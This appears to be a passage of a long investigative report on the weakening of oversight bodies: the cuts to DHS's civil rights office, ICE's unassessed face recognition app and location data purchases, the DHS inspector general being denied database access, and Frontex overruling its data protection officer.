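The office was in trouble by February 2025. Eight former officials described its last weeks to ProPublica. On a video call with Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, DHS's acting general counsel suggested looking into racketeering charges over a CRCL program that Congress had mandated. The program paid local charities for case workers who helped immigrants keep their court dates. CRCL's budget for traveling to detention centers fell to $1. Its leaders told staff to stop opening investigations based on news reports, which had been a common practice. DHS removed more than 100 of CRCL's 160 published investigation documents from its website.

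In early March, DHS asked the government's personnel agency to approve layoffs at CRCL and two smaller watchdogs, the ombudsman for immigration detention and an office that helped people whose immigration applications had gone wrong. Secretary Kristi Noem approved the plan on March 20. Notices sent the next day announced the "dissolution" of all three offices, and staff had to stop work immediately. According to Democracy Forward (2025), a legal group that represents the plaintiffs, staff could not transfer pending complaints to anyone else, including 778 at CRCL.

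Press accounts put CRCL's staff at the time at anywhere from "more than 100" to 150. The best figure is 147 positions, from a DHS official's sworn statement, *Declaration of Ronald J. Sartini* (Sartini, 2025). That count excludes senior executives, who were not part of the layoffs.

DHS spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin gave the department's reasons, saying it had to "streamline oversight to remove roadblocks to enforcement" and that CRCL's staff "often functioned as internal adversaries to slow down operations". Investigations do take up agents' time, and a department under orders to deport far more people would notice the delay. But Congress had made protecting civil rights part of DHS's mission, and an office could hardly do that without sometimes slowing operations.

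Sartini made a more careful case in court. He said the three offices had engaged in "unnecessary and sometimes duplicative" oversight beyond what the law required, that other DHS offices, including the inspector general's, already did some of this work, and that the cuts would return the three offices to their core duties. There may have been some overlap in public outreach, but there was very little in complaints, since the inspector general had taken two of the 3,104.

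### The lawsuit and a reversal on paper

Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights and two other groups sued in April 2025. They argued that the secretary may reorganize DHS but may not abolish an office that Congress created. DHS replied that all three offices would continue to perform their legal duties.

When the judge asked whether there was a plan to rebuild CRCL, a DHS official said he had a "notion of a plan", according to Tosado (2025), who had worked at CRCL for more than 20 years. On May 22 the department filed a plan that would give CRCL a head, 20 full-time employees, one more person to write reports, and some contractors.

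The next day Judge Ana Reyes declined to block the layoffs but ordered DHS to tell the public that the offices remained open. Public Citizen, another group representing the plaintiffs, reports in *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin* that DHS posted the notices that evening. Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights welcomed this as a reversal in *DHS Reverses Decision to Abolish Three Key Civil Rights Offices*, but the notices were only short notes at the top of each office's webpage. Most of the staff lost their jobs the same day.

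In July the judge denied the plaintiffs' request for an injunction as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute for it to resolve. In March 2026 she refused to reconsider, according to Democracy Forward's *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security’s Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights*. By then the plaintiffs had asked for a final judgment, based on DHS documents and its officials' sworn testimony.

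### What was left of CRCL

The request for judgment, Public Citizen (2026), gives the most detailed picture of CRCL after the cuts. The plaintiffs chose which figures to highlight, but most of the 2025 figures come from DHS.

| | Before the cuts | After March 21, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 147 positions, excluding senior executives | 2 full-time hires by December 5, 2025 |
| Complaints received | 3,104 in fiscal year 2023 | 5,989 by mid-December 2025 |
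| Complaints CRCL investigated itself | About 20% | 183, or about 3% |
| Cases closed | 310 from January 20 to March 21, 2025 | 1 from March 21 to August 13, 2025 |
| Recommendations, informal resolutions and advice from investigations | 653 in fiscal year 2023 | 1 draft recommendation by mid-December 2025 |

The 20% figure comes from a report in *The Guardian*, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* summarizes in a timeline of the cuts. If that rate held in fiscal year 2023, CRCL investigated roughly 620 complaints that year. After the cuts, it opened 183 investigations in almost nine months. By that estimate, the annual rate of investigations fell by more than half, even though complaints were arriving much faster.

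CRCL also referred 371 complaints to other parts of DHS. That leaves about 5,400 that it had neither investigated nor referred by the end of 2025. Not all of them would have deserved an investigation, because the old CRCL also settled many complaints informally and dropped others. Referrals also meant less than before, because the agency named in the complaint no longer had to report its findings to CRCL, and CRCL could choose whether to follow up.

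Filing a complaint also became harder. People had to use an online form and write in English, whereas CRCL had accepted letters and emails, and complaints in several other languages. The office's phone number stopped working.

The two new investigators did not start until August 11. The acting head, Troup Hemenway, was also DHS's principal deputy chief of staff, a senior aide to the secretary whose department he was supposed to check. Sartini served as his deputy while also running one of the other watchdog offices and helping to run the third. On policy, Sartini recalled making "minor edits to a few" documents, and Hemenway could not recall making any.

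*The Guardian* later counted about 40 people working at CRCL. That figure probably includes contractors, whom DHS had always planned to use, and perhaps staff on loan. Contractors can sort complaints, but they are in a poor position to tell the head of ICE that a program should change.

DHS officials gave two reasons for hiring so few people. Security checks took longer than expected because the staff who run them were busy with a surge of new ICE agents. The administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 also gave CRCL about a tenth of its previous funding, enough for four full-time employees, so Hemenway thought hiring more "wouldn't be prudent". The second reason is circular, because DHS had proposed the cut itself and then cited the proposal as a reason it could not carry out the staffing plan it had given the judge.

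### An app without a privacy assessment

The 2023 face recognition directive disappeared from the DHS website between February 14 and 19, 2025, while CRCL still existed, and its address still led to an error page in July 2026. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, alleges that DHS rescinded the directive in those days. EPIC infers this from the removal and from how agents have behaved since. The complaint also lists a 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps among the rules DHS has dropped. That policy let an app collect personal data only if the data was directly needed for a DHS mission, and the department had to justify the collection in writing.

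In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed, based on leaked emails, that ICE was using Mobile Fortify. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, immigration officials can use the app to capture people's faces and fingerprints without their consent, and DHS keeps the data for 15 years, even when the person is a US citizen.

A successful face search can reveal more than a name. EPIC describes the face search in the Automated Targeting System, a large database that CBP uses to vet travelers and cargo. An agent uploads a photo, and the system compares it with images DHS already holds, including passport photos. If it finds a match, the agent can pull up the same records that a search by name or Social Security number would return. Those records come from more than a dozen federal systems and from companies that sell data such as license plate sightings. Agents can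 also add people they find suspicious to photo galleries for future searches.

Officials completed a privacy threshold analysis of Mobile Fortify, the first step of DHS's privacy review, and found that the app needed a full privacy impact assessment. But ICE did not carry out an assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify, according to a letter that EPIC (2025) published in November. The letter attributes the decision on how to handle the requirement to privacy officers at CBP and ICE, who worked for the agencies that wanted the app.

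Managers had left the ADVISE pilots out of the paperwork. The paperwork for Mobile Fortify correctly showed that an assessment was needed, but agents used the app without one, and the required sign-off did not delay the program.

There is a reasonable case for the app. Agents often stop people who carry no identification or give a false name, and a quick face search could clear up a mistake that might otherwise put a citizen in detention. The department would normally make that argument in an impact assessment, where it would also have had to explain why it needs to keep a citizen's photo for 15 years after the search has shown that the person is a citizen.

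CRCL's oversight of face recognition stopped with the layoffs, according to a whistleblower group's report that Migrant Insider's *Not Our Job Anymore* summarizes, and the office had no investigators when the public learned of Mobile Fortify. Even a fully staffed CRCL could not have blocked the app. Going by the Maryland case, it might have won some conditions on how agents used the app, but probably only after they had scanned a lot of people.

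### Labeling privacy reviews as drafts

DHS released the Mobile Fortify questionnaire to 404 Media under the Freedom of Information Act. It had released such documents before, sometimes with parts blacked out.

In December 2025 the DHS Privacy Office ordered officials to label every future threshold analysis "draft", "pre-decisional" and "deliberative", so that the documents could be withheld entirely under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. WIRED reported the order on March 10, 2026, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure* summarizes WIRED's findings.

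The exemption is meant to let officials argue frankly before they make a decision, which is sensible. But as the Freedom of the Press Foundation points out, an official who has signed a threshold analysis has already decided whether the system needs more review, even if the document is called a draft. Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at EPIC, added in *WIRED* (2026) that the law calls for narrow redactions, not wholesale secrecy.

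Some of CBP's privacy and records officials also questioned whether the orders were legal. WIRED reported that DHS removed several of them from their posts. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says the department fired one official in response to the Mobile Fortify release. These were career staff, who normally stay in their jobs when administrations change.

The removals may have been part of a wider effort to force out senior staff. The Washington Examiner's *At least 15 senior CBP employees were pushed out under Noem* (2026) cited three unnamed federal sources in reporting that Noem and her adviser Corey Lewandowski had forced more than 15 senior CBP staff to resign, retire, move or leave between October 2025 and February 2026.

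The secrecy order came from the same Privacy Office that had published a report on ADVISE in 2007 that embarrassed the department. But the office had always depended on the secretary's tolerance. Outsiders learned that Mobile Fortify lacked an assessment only because they could read the questionnaire. If later systems stop at the same stage, outsiders may never learn that those systems lack one too.

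### After Noem

Noem's tenure ended on March 5, 2026, shortly after combative hearings in Congress and allegations that she had obstructed the inspector general, according to WOLA's *U.S.-Mexico Border Update* (2026). Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, had the chance to rehire the CBP officials and rebuild the watchdog offices.

DHS has shown little sign of rebuilding these offices. In May 2026 it told employees that it was closing the detention ombudsman's office, one of the three it had promised the court it would keep. It blamed a lack of money in the spending bill that had just ended a shutdown of the department. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project points out that the law that created the office is still in force and that the bill did not require the closure.

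CRCL still exists, but it is hard to tell what it does. In April 2026 American Oversight, a group that requests government records, asked DHS for the status of every case CRCL had opened since the layoffs. By June 3 the group had received only an acknowledgment and a notice that DHS would take extra time, so it sued, according to its *Complaint* (2026).

EPIC and three people who had watched immigration agents at work sued Mullin and DHS in July. One of them, Nicole Cleland of Minnesota, says a Border Patrol agent stopped his car in a residential street, walked up to her and told her he had "facial recognition". The plaintiffs allege that DHS stores information about such observers and has used it to punish some, for example by canceling their membership in programs that speed travelers through airport security. The 2023 directive addressed this directly, but it is gone, so the plaintiffs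 are relying on the Constitution and the Privacy Act of 1974. The act bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech, except records that bear on authorized law enforcement work. The case may well depend on how broadly a court interprets that exception.

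## The homeland security inspector general, phone location data and withdrawn database access

After DHS laid off most of its civil rights staff and moved to keep its privacy questionnaires secret, its inspector general (IG), Joseph Cuffari, was the only watchdog in the department that could still examine programs on a large scale. In September 2023 he had reported that three DHS agencies broke the law when they bought phone location data. The purchases stopped, but two years later Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) paid for a new tracking tool. By then DHS agencies were refusing to give the IG's staff access to databases, and they soon cut off access to one database that his office had used for about ten years.

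### Location data without a privacy assessment

Many phone apps record where the phone is, and some developers sell those records to data brokers, who resell them. DHS calls the product commercial telemetry data. The records may not include a name, but a phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday is easy to connect to a person. An agency ordinarily needs a warrant to get the same history from a phone company, but the DHS agencies bought it from brokers without one.

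Senator Ron Wyden and three colleagues asked the IG in October 2020 to look into purchases of phone location data by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The IG's staff also examined ICE and the Secret Service, and found that all three agencies had bought the data without the privacy impact assessments that the E-Government Act requires. ICE alone had nine contracts and access to two databases in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and ran more than 16,000 searches, according to FedScoop's *ICE says it's stopped using commercial telemetry data*. ICE officials had argued that the data was "anonymized" and therefore not personal information.

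Employees also shared accounts and passwords, which makes it hard to tell who ran a search, and supervisors did not review the logs for signs of abuse. One CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers.

Cuffari recommended that ICE and CBP stop using the data until they had approved assessments, and that DHS write a department-wide policy. ICE refused to stop. DHS argued on its behalf that the data was "an important mission contributor" and could produce leads. That may be true, but it does not answer the finding, because an approved assessment would have let ICE continue lawfully. Cuffari could only keep listing the recommendation as unresolved.

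### How the purchases stopped and resumed

CBP let its last contracts for the data expire in September 2023, and ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using the data. Wyden (2026), a letter that dozens of other lawmakers also signed, credits the IG's investigation and pressure from Congress for ICE's decision. Both probably contributed, but demand may have been falling well before the IG published anything. FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data* reports that ICE said it had received no new requests for the data since December 2022, and that no operational unit had had approval to buy it since 2021.

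ICE also kept open the possibility of resuming. While it was telling reporters it had stopped, it had a draft privacy assessment under review at the DHS Privacy Office. CBP issued its own assessment in August 2024, about a year after it stopped buying, and said there that its suppliers had used only data from people who agreed to the sale. Five months later the Federal Trade Commission finalized an order against Venntel, a broker that had supplied both CBP and ICE, for selling location data without consent.

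In September 2025 ICE bought two tools from the surveillance company Penlink for $2 million, according to 404 Media and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026). One of them, Webloc, shows which phones were in a given place at a given time and where else those phones have been. Wyden's office asked ICE for a briefing, which ICE scheduled for February 2026 but canceled the day before. On March 3 Wyden and the other lawmakers asked Cuffari to investigate location data a second time.

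DHS had told the IG that it would finish the department-wide policy by June 2024. The government's public tracker still listed that recommendation as open on September 9, 2026, according to *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open* (2026). The missing policy matters because ICE had stopped voluntarily and could resume. DHS was also filing fewer privacy assessments, with 24 in 2024, eight in 2025 and none in the opening months of 2026, according to SC Media's (2026) summary of FedScoop's reporting.

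### Eleven refusals

On March 2, 2026, Cuffari wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office for several months. His letter came with a list of 11 refusals. Senator Gary Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, attached it to a letter of his own.

| System | Who controls access | What the IG's staff met with |
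|---|---|---|
| Enforcement Integrated Database, on immigration enforcement | ICE | Lost access on November 19, 2025 |
| Integrated Security Management System, on staff eligible to see classified material | DHS | Investigators lost standing access on September 29, 2025 |
| BorderStat, on border crossings and inspections | CBP | No direct access |
| TECS, on border screening | CBP | No access |
| Unified Immigration Portal, on arrests, detentions and releases | CBP | Ready-made extracts only |
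| Secure Flight, on airline passenger screening | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Extracts only |
| Integrated Decision Support | ICE | No access |
| Counterintelligence Information Management System | DHS intelligence office | No access for a criminal case or for an audit (two refusals) |
| Secret programs belonging to other intelligence agencies | DHS intelligence office | No final security briefing, although the owners had approved access (two refusals) |

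The 11 entries on the list cover fewer than 11 projects, since three concern the same criminal case. Some involve audits or general risk analysis, though news reports sometimes describe all 11 as blocked investigations. Cuffari wrote that he had left further denials and delays off the list.

At least one of these disputes began with a request made under the previous president. The office asked for access to BorderStat on January 10, 2025, ten days before the change of administration. That is the earliest entry on the list apart from ICE's enforcement database, which the office had long been using. Most of the list dates from the months after April 2025.

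### Why an extract does not replace direct access

In several of these cases the agency offered some data. TSA, for example, gave the IG's staff extracts from Secure Flight, which are files an agency employee produces by running a search. If an extract has 50,000 passenger records, the auditors can check those records for errors, but they cannot tell whether the search should have returned 60,000. Cuffari's staff reported that they could not validate the data TSA had sent.

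They had the same difficulty with BorderStat. Without direct access, they could not judge for themselves whether CBP's data was complete or reliable, and errors in an agency's figures can carry over into an audit that relies on them. In the ADVISE case, the IG's auditors had caught the use of personal data by watching a pilot run.

For about ten years, the office had used the ICE database in numerous audits and inspections, and to decide what to examine next. Losing direct access made it harder to find problems the office did not already suspect, because an auditor requesting an extract has to know roughly what to ask for, while someone searching the database may notice a pattern that nobody outside ICE knew about. ICE ended the access at the request of CBP, which the IG also reviews.

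Criminal investigators used to have standing access to the personnel security system, so they could look up a suspect without telling anyone. Now they have to ask case by case, and a request may reveal the suspect's name to one of the suspect's colleagues or friends.

Cuffari called one criminal case "particularly egregious". Another law enforcement agency had asked his office to join an investigation with national security implications, and on April 3, 2025, his investigators requested access to the counterintelligence database. In July the department promised access if the director of national intelligence authorized it. The IG got that authorization on September 5, but the DHS intelligence office still refused. DHS proposed conditions that would have required investigators to describe the case to people who might have been connected to it.

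The same office held up Cuffari's review of how the Secret Service handles threat intelligence, which he opened after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The agency that owned the relevant secret program had approved his access, but from September 2025 the DHS intelligence office would not give him the formal briefing he needed first, a step he described as purely ministerial.

### The department's reply

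Cuffari asked Secretary Kristi Noem for help in December 2025, and the department's general counsel, James Percival, answered on January 30, 2026. According to Cuffari, Percival would not release the records until the IG justified his requests under a framework of "six distinct variables", which Cuffari called manufactured and confusing. Percival cited no law that limited the IG's access, whereas the FBI's lawyers had cited particular statutes in their own dispute.

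Percival also accused the IG of wanting "continuous, unlimited, and real time access" to every DHS system and suggested he might go on "fishing expeditions". Cuffari denied both. Noem made a similar complaint to the House Judiciary Committee on March 4, according to an article from The Hill republished by QOSHE as *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he's been 'systematically obstructed'* (2026). She said Cuffari could see anything if he provided a "scoping memo", but that he wanted "unfettered access to every single thing in the department". DHS later said it required such a memo for classified databases, partly because other intelligence agencies own much of the information in them.

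This argument has some merit, because every extra person with a live connection to a counterintelligence database is a security risk, and an agency is entitled to ask why someone needs one. But it applies to only part of the list. Several of the databases concern immigration enforcement, and Cuffari's staff had used one of them for a decade. The inspector general already gives agencies written notice of each audit. Where other agencies own the secret programs, they had agreed to the access.

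Criminal investigations work differently, because a scoping memo could warn the people under investigation. Mark Greenblatt, who was the Interior Department's inspector general for five years, told The Hill he had never given his department a scoping memo for an investigation or heard of another inspector general doing so.

Noem's office also asked Cuffari for a list of all his pending work, including criminal investigations, so she could consider whether to stop any of it. The law lets the secretary halt some sensitive reviews, but no DHS secretary had formally used that power. Percival said neither he nor Noem had tried to stop an investigation.

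Senator Tammy Duckworth saw the request as a threat. Cuffari had told her that Percival repeatedly "reminded" his office of the secretary's power. She suspected that this explained why the IG had not quickly opened an investigation after Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti, a US citizen, in Minneapolis in January 2026. She was guessing at the IG's motive, and if there was pressure, it did not stop the office from announcing eight reviews of immigration enforcement in early February, including one of how ICE investigates complaints of excessive force.

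The department could also limit who read a finished report. The IG had tested airport checkpoints by sending undercover staff through them with simulated weapons and explosives. In September 2025 DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The list included three members of Congress but none of TSA's leaders, who would have to fix the problem. Noem told lawmakers that the department had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026 Cuffari wrote to TSA to ask for evidence of this, saying he had received none.

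### What Congress did

The letter drew criticism from both parties. Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026) reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, confronted Noem about it at a March 3 hearing and said he would hold up Senate business until officials answered his questions. Percival had written that a complaint to Congress would be in "bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation". Peters told his staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee to investigate whether this obstructed the IG's communications with lawmakers.

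Noem lost her job that week. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a newsletter article on presidential power, links her dismissal to a $220 million advertising campaign that Cuffari was also investigating. It suggests he may have been effective because the White House already wanted her gone. If so, the episode is weak evidence that the inspector general had leverage of his own.

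As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that her departure had led DHS to restore the IG's access to the databases. In Just Security's *How Secretary Mullin Can Reform DHS* (2026), two lawyers for whistleblowers put the IG's independence first on a list of suggestions for her successor, Markwayne Mullin. On November 4 the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) renewed all their unanswered requests to the department and set a deadline of December 2. Their letter covered DHS oversight in general and did not mention the IG's databases.

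A funding lapse in the spring also led the IG to pause about 85% of his audits and reviews, including work on detention centers and no-bid contracts, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). Criminal investigators kept working without pay. In June, the office announced new reviews of deaths and the use of force in ICE detention.

One audit may answer some of the questions about surveillance technology. Cuffari (2026) told two senators in February that his staff would examine how DHS collects, shares and secures biometric and other personal data for immigration enforcement. The office does not appear to have published the results by early December. It was still criticizing the department in September, when it reported that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns. DHS called part of that criticism "simply incorrect" (Newhouse,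 2026).

### Earlier findings against the IG

Cuffari was an unlikely defender of an IG's right to information, because he had once kept a similar refusal from Congress. While his office was investigating the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, the Secret Service refused some of its requests and erased text messages related to the attack. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) complained that he had not told Congress promptly about either. SC Media (2022) reported that his staff had drafted an alert to Congress in April 2022, but the office never sent it.

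The following year his office agreed to pay a former deputy $1.17 million to settle a dispute (Government Executive, *DHS inspector general pays $1.2M settlement to former deputy*, 2023). Cuffari admitted no wrongdoing. In 2024 a panel of federal watchdogs concluded that he had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct. Most of the misconduct concerned an outside investigation into former employees (Government Executive, 2026). The panel recommended discipline "up to and including removal", but President Biden took no action (POGO, *Who's Watching DHS?*, 2025).

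None of this makes the 2026 list less credible, since it gives dates and project numbers that the department could check. But it weakens his position, because officials who want to ignore him can point to his record, and employees who know how he treated former colleagues may be slower to bring him information.

### The dismissals of January 2025

President Trump kept Cuffari when he dismissed many other inspectors general on January 24, 2025. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 17 dismissals that day, while POGO and the Congressional Research Service count 18. Each dismissed inspector general received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Eight of them sued, and the court found the removals improper but did not reinstate them.

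Pasternak lists at least four more removals since then, two of them soon after criticism of the administration. The IG for the US Agency for International Development lost his job a day after warning that staff cuts had undermined controls on $8.2 billion in aid. In May 2025 René Rocque, the acting IG at the Education Department, told House committees that the department was denying her staff documents and interviews, and Trump removed her less than two weeks later.

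Cuffari made much the same complaint as Rocque had the year before, and was still in office six months later. He may have fared better than Rocque because Noem had poor standing at the White House, or because a Republican senator took up his letter. Either way, an IG deciding whether to report a refusal to Congress now has to consider what happened to Rocque.

The president has also filled some of the vacancies with people close to the administration. Executive Functions counts eight new Senate-confirmed IGs, most of whom have such ties. The one at the Defense Department froze a staff proposal to evaluate military strikes on suspected drug boats because he wanted to consult the department's leaders first. By contrast, an acting IG there had earlier completed a report very critical of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He was a career official without Senate confirmation, but the Republican and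 Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the report.

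## Frontex: a data protection officer overruled inside and supported from outside

When the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its inspector general's database access, he could complain to Congress but had no regulator to appeal to. Data protection officers at European Union agencies can appeal to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which can ban an agency from processing personal data, whereas PCLOB can only advise.

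In 2021, the management of Frontex, the EU's border agency, pushed through rules for a larger data program over many of its data protection officer's objections. Frontex suspended the expansion after the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) raised similar objections. But Frontex had also been automatically passing information from interviews with migrants to Europol, the EU's police agency, and continued to do so until the EDPS reported on it in May 2023.

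### Two officers with different protections

Frontex is based in Warsaw and supports national border guards, increasingly with its own uniformed force. An executive director runs the agency under a management board that includes representatives of the member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive.

Nayra Perez, a Spanish lawyer, was Frontex's data protection officer during the dispute. Like other EU agencies, Frontex chooses its own officer but needs the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) to dismiss one early. The officer's staff serve as the agency's main contact for the EDPS, according to Frontex's *Vacancy Notice for Deputy Data Protection Officer* (2024).

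The fundamental rights officer checks whether Frontex's operations respect rights such as asylum. The management board appoints the officer, as in Frontex's *Management Board Decision 19/2021 on the appointment of the Fundamental Rights Officer* (2021), and decides who writes the officer's annual appraisal. The rule on EDPS consent does not cover this post. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1896* (2019), the law that governs Frontex, requires the agency to get the officer's endorsement for its fundamental rights strategy. This power over a policy document is much weaker than a required sign-off on operations would be.

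Both offices were understaffed. The 2019 regulation required Frontex to recruit at least 40 fundamental rights monitors, who observe operations for the fundamental rights officer, by December 5, 2020. Frontex missed the deadline. An interim fundamental rights officer held the post until the board made a permanent appointment in 2021.

Perez complained in 2021 of a "staggering lack of resources". When a human rights group reported that Frontex officers had photographed migrants with their own phones, she blamed delays in her inquiry on a similar shortage, according to the Border Violence Monitoring Network's *EDPS Conclusions*. The EDPS investigated and recommended that Frontex write a clear policy against the practice.

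### What the program collected

The dispute centers on a program called Processing of Personal Data for Risk Analysis, or PeDRA. It began in 2016, after the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, and worked in three steps.

1. Frontex officers held "debriefing interviews" with people who had just crossed the border. They asked about the journey and who had organized it.
2. The officers wrote reports that could include the names, phone numbers and descriptions of people the interviewee had linked to smuggling, trafficking or terrorism.
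3. Frontex sent the reports to Europol, which checked the details against its criminal databases and stored them.

Frontex also used the interviews to study migration routes. From 2016 through 2021, it sent Europol data on 11,254 people, according to a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) investigation published in Detektor (2022).

The 2019 regulation gave Frontex a larger role and required new internal rules on personal data. The board adopted two sets on December 21, 2021. The more contentious set, Frontex's *Management Board Decision 69/2021* (2021), covered data for identifying suspects of cross-border crime. It let Frontex draw on social media monitoring and commercial databases as well as interviews. It also allowed Frontex to process information about ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health, DNA and sexual orientation where "strictly necessary", on the grounds, for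 example, that a medical device might help identify a suspect and sexual orientation might help identify a trafficking victim.

BIRN's investigation somewhat overstated the scope of the rules. It reported that guards would be able to collect such data from all migrants, but the rules cover suspects, their associates, and victims and witnesses whose information adds to a suspect's file. Niovi Vavoula, a law professor quoted in the article, warned that Frontex might keep the data forever. The rules require deletion after three years without new information about a person, although new reports could keep a file open much longer.

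### How management handled the officer's advice

Perez had been drafting rules on this subject since 2018. In April 2021 the executive director, Fabrice Leggeri, gave the drafting to the agency's operational and legal staff and left her with an advisory role. In May the staff held a first meeting without telling her.

There was a reasonable case for the change. The new regulation had been in force since December 2019, and Frontex still lacked the rules it required. An officer who writes the rules may also find it harder to judge them independently. Perez objected to how staff then handled her advice. In Frontex's *Opinion of the Data Protection Officer* (2021), issued on October 7, she accepted that management could disregard her advice, but argued that it should do so openly at the end, after seeing her full opinion. Instead, staff were bargaining over her advice while they wrote the draft,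 so management might never see what she had recommended.

The data protection officer made nearly 100 recommendations. Frontex accepted about half and did not reply to her about the rest. She repeated her main concerns in a second *Opinion of the Data Protection Officer* (2021), dated November 16.

| Subject | Perez's advice | Rules adopted in December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data, such as sexual orientation | Prove it is strictly necessary, with real past cases | Allowed where strictly necessary, with hypothetical examples |
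| Checking suspects against social media | Probably outside Frontex's legal powers | Allowed |
| Sending data to Europol | Remove a clause that gave "carte blanche" for bulk transfers | Frontex must verify that each transfer is necessary |
| Grounds for suspicion | Drop the test of evidence or two sources, and have staff record their reasons | Test kept, in a looser form |
| Her own role | Proper and timely involvement in all data protection issues | Accepted almost word for word |

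The data protection officer warned that the proposed test for grounds for suspicion would reduce the amount of data Frontex could take in. Her advice on this point would have made the program easier to run, which suggests she was not simply trying to block it. But she also saw a "serious risk of function creep", meaning that a border agency would gradually turn itself into a criminal investigation agency. She advised Frontex to consult the EDPS before adopting the rules, so that it would not have to amend them soon afterward.

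The board met the next day. According to the minutes (Frontex, 2021), the official presenting the draft conceded that the agency had consulted Perez twice at very short notice, and added that her latest opinion had arrived too late to take into account. Denmark asked for more time, partly because the draft did not reflect her opinion, and the Netherlands supported the request. The Commission's representative called the text "more than mature for adoption" and pointed out that the law did not require consulting the EDPS. In an email to Leggeri that July, the Commission had called the data protection rules an "absolute political priority".

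The board adopted the rules five weeks later. Perez had the right to advise and used it fully, but she could not make management wait.

### The regulator's opinions and the press investigation

Frontex sent the companion rules, which covered most of its other uses of personal data, to the EDPS on January 31, 2022. The EDPS asked for Perez's opinion on them and received it eight days later. On June 7 the EDPS issued critical opinions on both sets of rules.

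On the companion rules, the EDPS (2022) found that Frontex had not shown a legal basis for processing sensitive data at all. In its opinion on the rules about suspects, the EDPS told Frontex to remove "associates" because the regulation did not list them among the people whose data Frontex could process. It also stressed that Frontex's role in fighting crime was to support the police and Europol, a point close to Perez's about function creep.

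These opinions were also advisory, but the body that issued them could follow them with an order. In April the EDPS had already reprimanded Frontex for moving its computer services to the cloud without a timely assessment of the risks, according to Agence Europe's *Frontex has not complied with all its personal data protection obligations*. That November, the head of the EDPS told the European Parliament that Frontex had suspended the expansion in July (Wiewiórowski (2022), in *Exchange of personal data between Frontex and Europol*).

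BIRN published its investigation on July 7, using leaked minutes and documents it had obtained under access laws. Frontex had first told the reporters that Perez played an "active, pivotal role". Shortly before publication, it admitted it could have involved her more closely and said she would now redraft the rules along the lines the EDPS wanted. The next day, Frontex denied sharing migrants' data under a vast transfer program, in Agence Europe's *Frontex denies mass transfer of migrants' personal data* (2022). It said it processed data on criminal networks and that the expansion was "not yet in place".

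The regulator probably deserves most of the credit for the suspension, since Frontex was promising to follow the regulator's recommendations before the article appeared. The change of leadership after Leggeri resigned in April, during a separate scandal over migrants being illegally turned back at the border, may also have helped. The reporters made Frontex change its account of how it had treated Perez.

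Frontex then began asking the EDPS before acting. In January 2023 it formally consulted the EDPS on whether it could process data on suspects' "associates" and "contacts". In an opinion that May, the EDPS (2024) answered that Frontex could not, because Europol's definitions of both terms cover people who merely know a suspect. In August 2023 the EDPS told Frontex that its revised rules fell short, according to Eurasia Review's *Frontex Illegally Processing Migrants' Data, EU Watchdog Says*.

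### Automatic transfers to Europol

The original program continued unchanged after the expansion was suspended. The EDPS audited Frontex in October 2022 and found that the agency was sending Europol everything it collected about suspects in the interviews, without any assessment. The 2019 regulation allowed a transfer only where Europol strictly needed the data. Frontex's own 2021 rules also required a check, so the rules reflected Perez's position on this point, but the agency's practice had not changed.

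On November 8, 2022, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, told a parliamentary committee about the automatic transfers. At the same hearing, Frontex's deputy director, Uku Särekanno, said the agency assessed transfers case by case. Solomon's *Frontex unlawfully shared thousands of people's personal data with Europol* (2025) reports that Frontex, Europol and the Commission had coordinated their messages beforehand. Frontex replied that Särekanno had spoken in good faith, based on what the agency understood at the time.

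The transfers continued for almost seven more months. In its audit report of May 2023, the EDPS found that Frontex treated as a suspect anyone an interviewee mentioned, even people the interviewee had only heard about. The EDPS also had "serious doubts" about whether the interviews complied with data protection law, according to WTOP's *EU data authority launches probe into Frontex migrant interview breaches* (2023). Frontex maintained that the interviews were voluntary and anonymous, but the EDPS found that some reports contained enough detail to identify the interviewee.

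Frontex stopped the transfers five days after the EDPS adopted the report. On January 8, 2025, the EDPS (2025) formally reprimanded the agency for a "severe breach" of the regulation, but went no further because Frontex had stopped so quickly. Between the halt and the reprimand, Frontex sent Europol data on suspects only once, after an individual assessment.

From 2020 through 2022, Frontex sent Europol 4,397 interview reports. Europol used them to process data on 937 suspects and to write 875 intelligence reports for national police forces. Both agencies say this kind of information helps expose smuggling networks and supports prosecutions. The figures don't show how often the information led to a conviction or harmed an innocent person.

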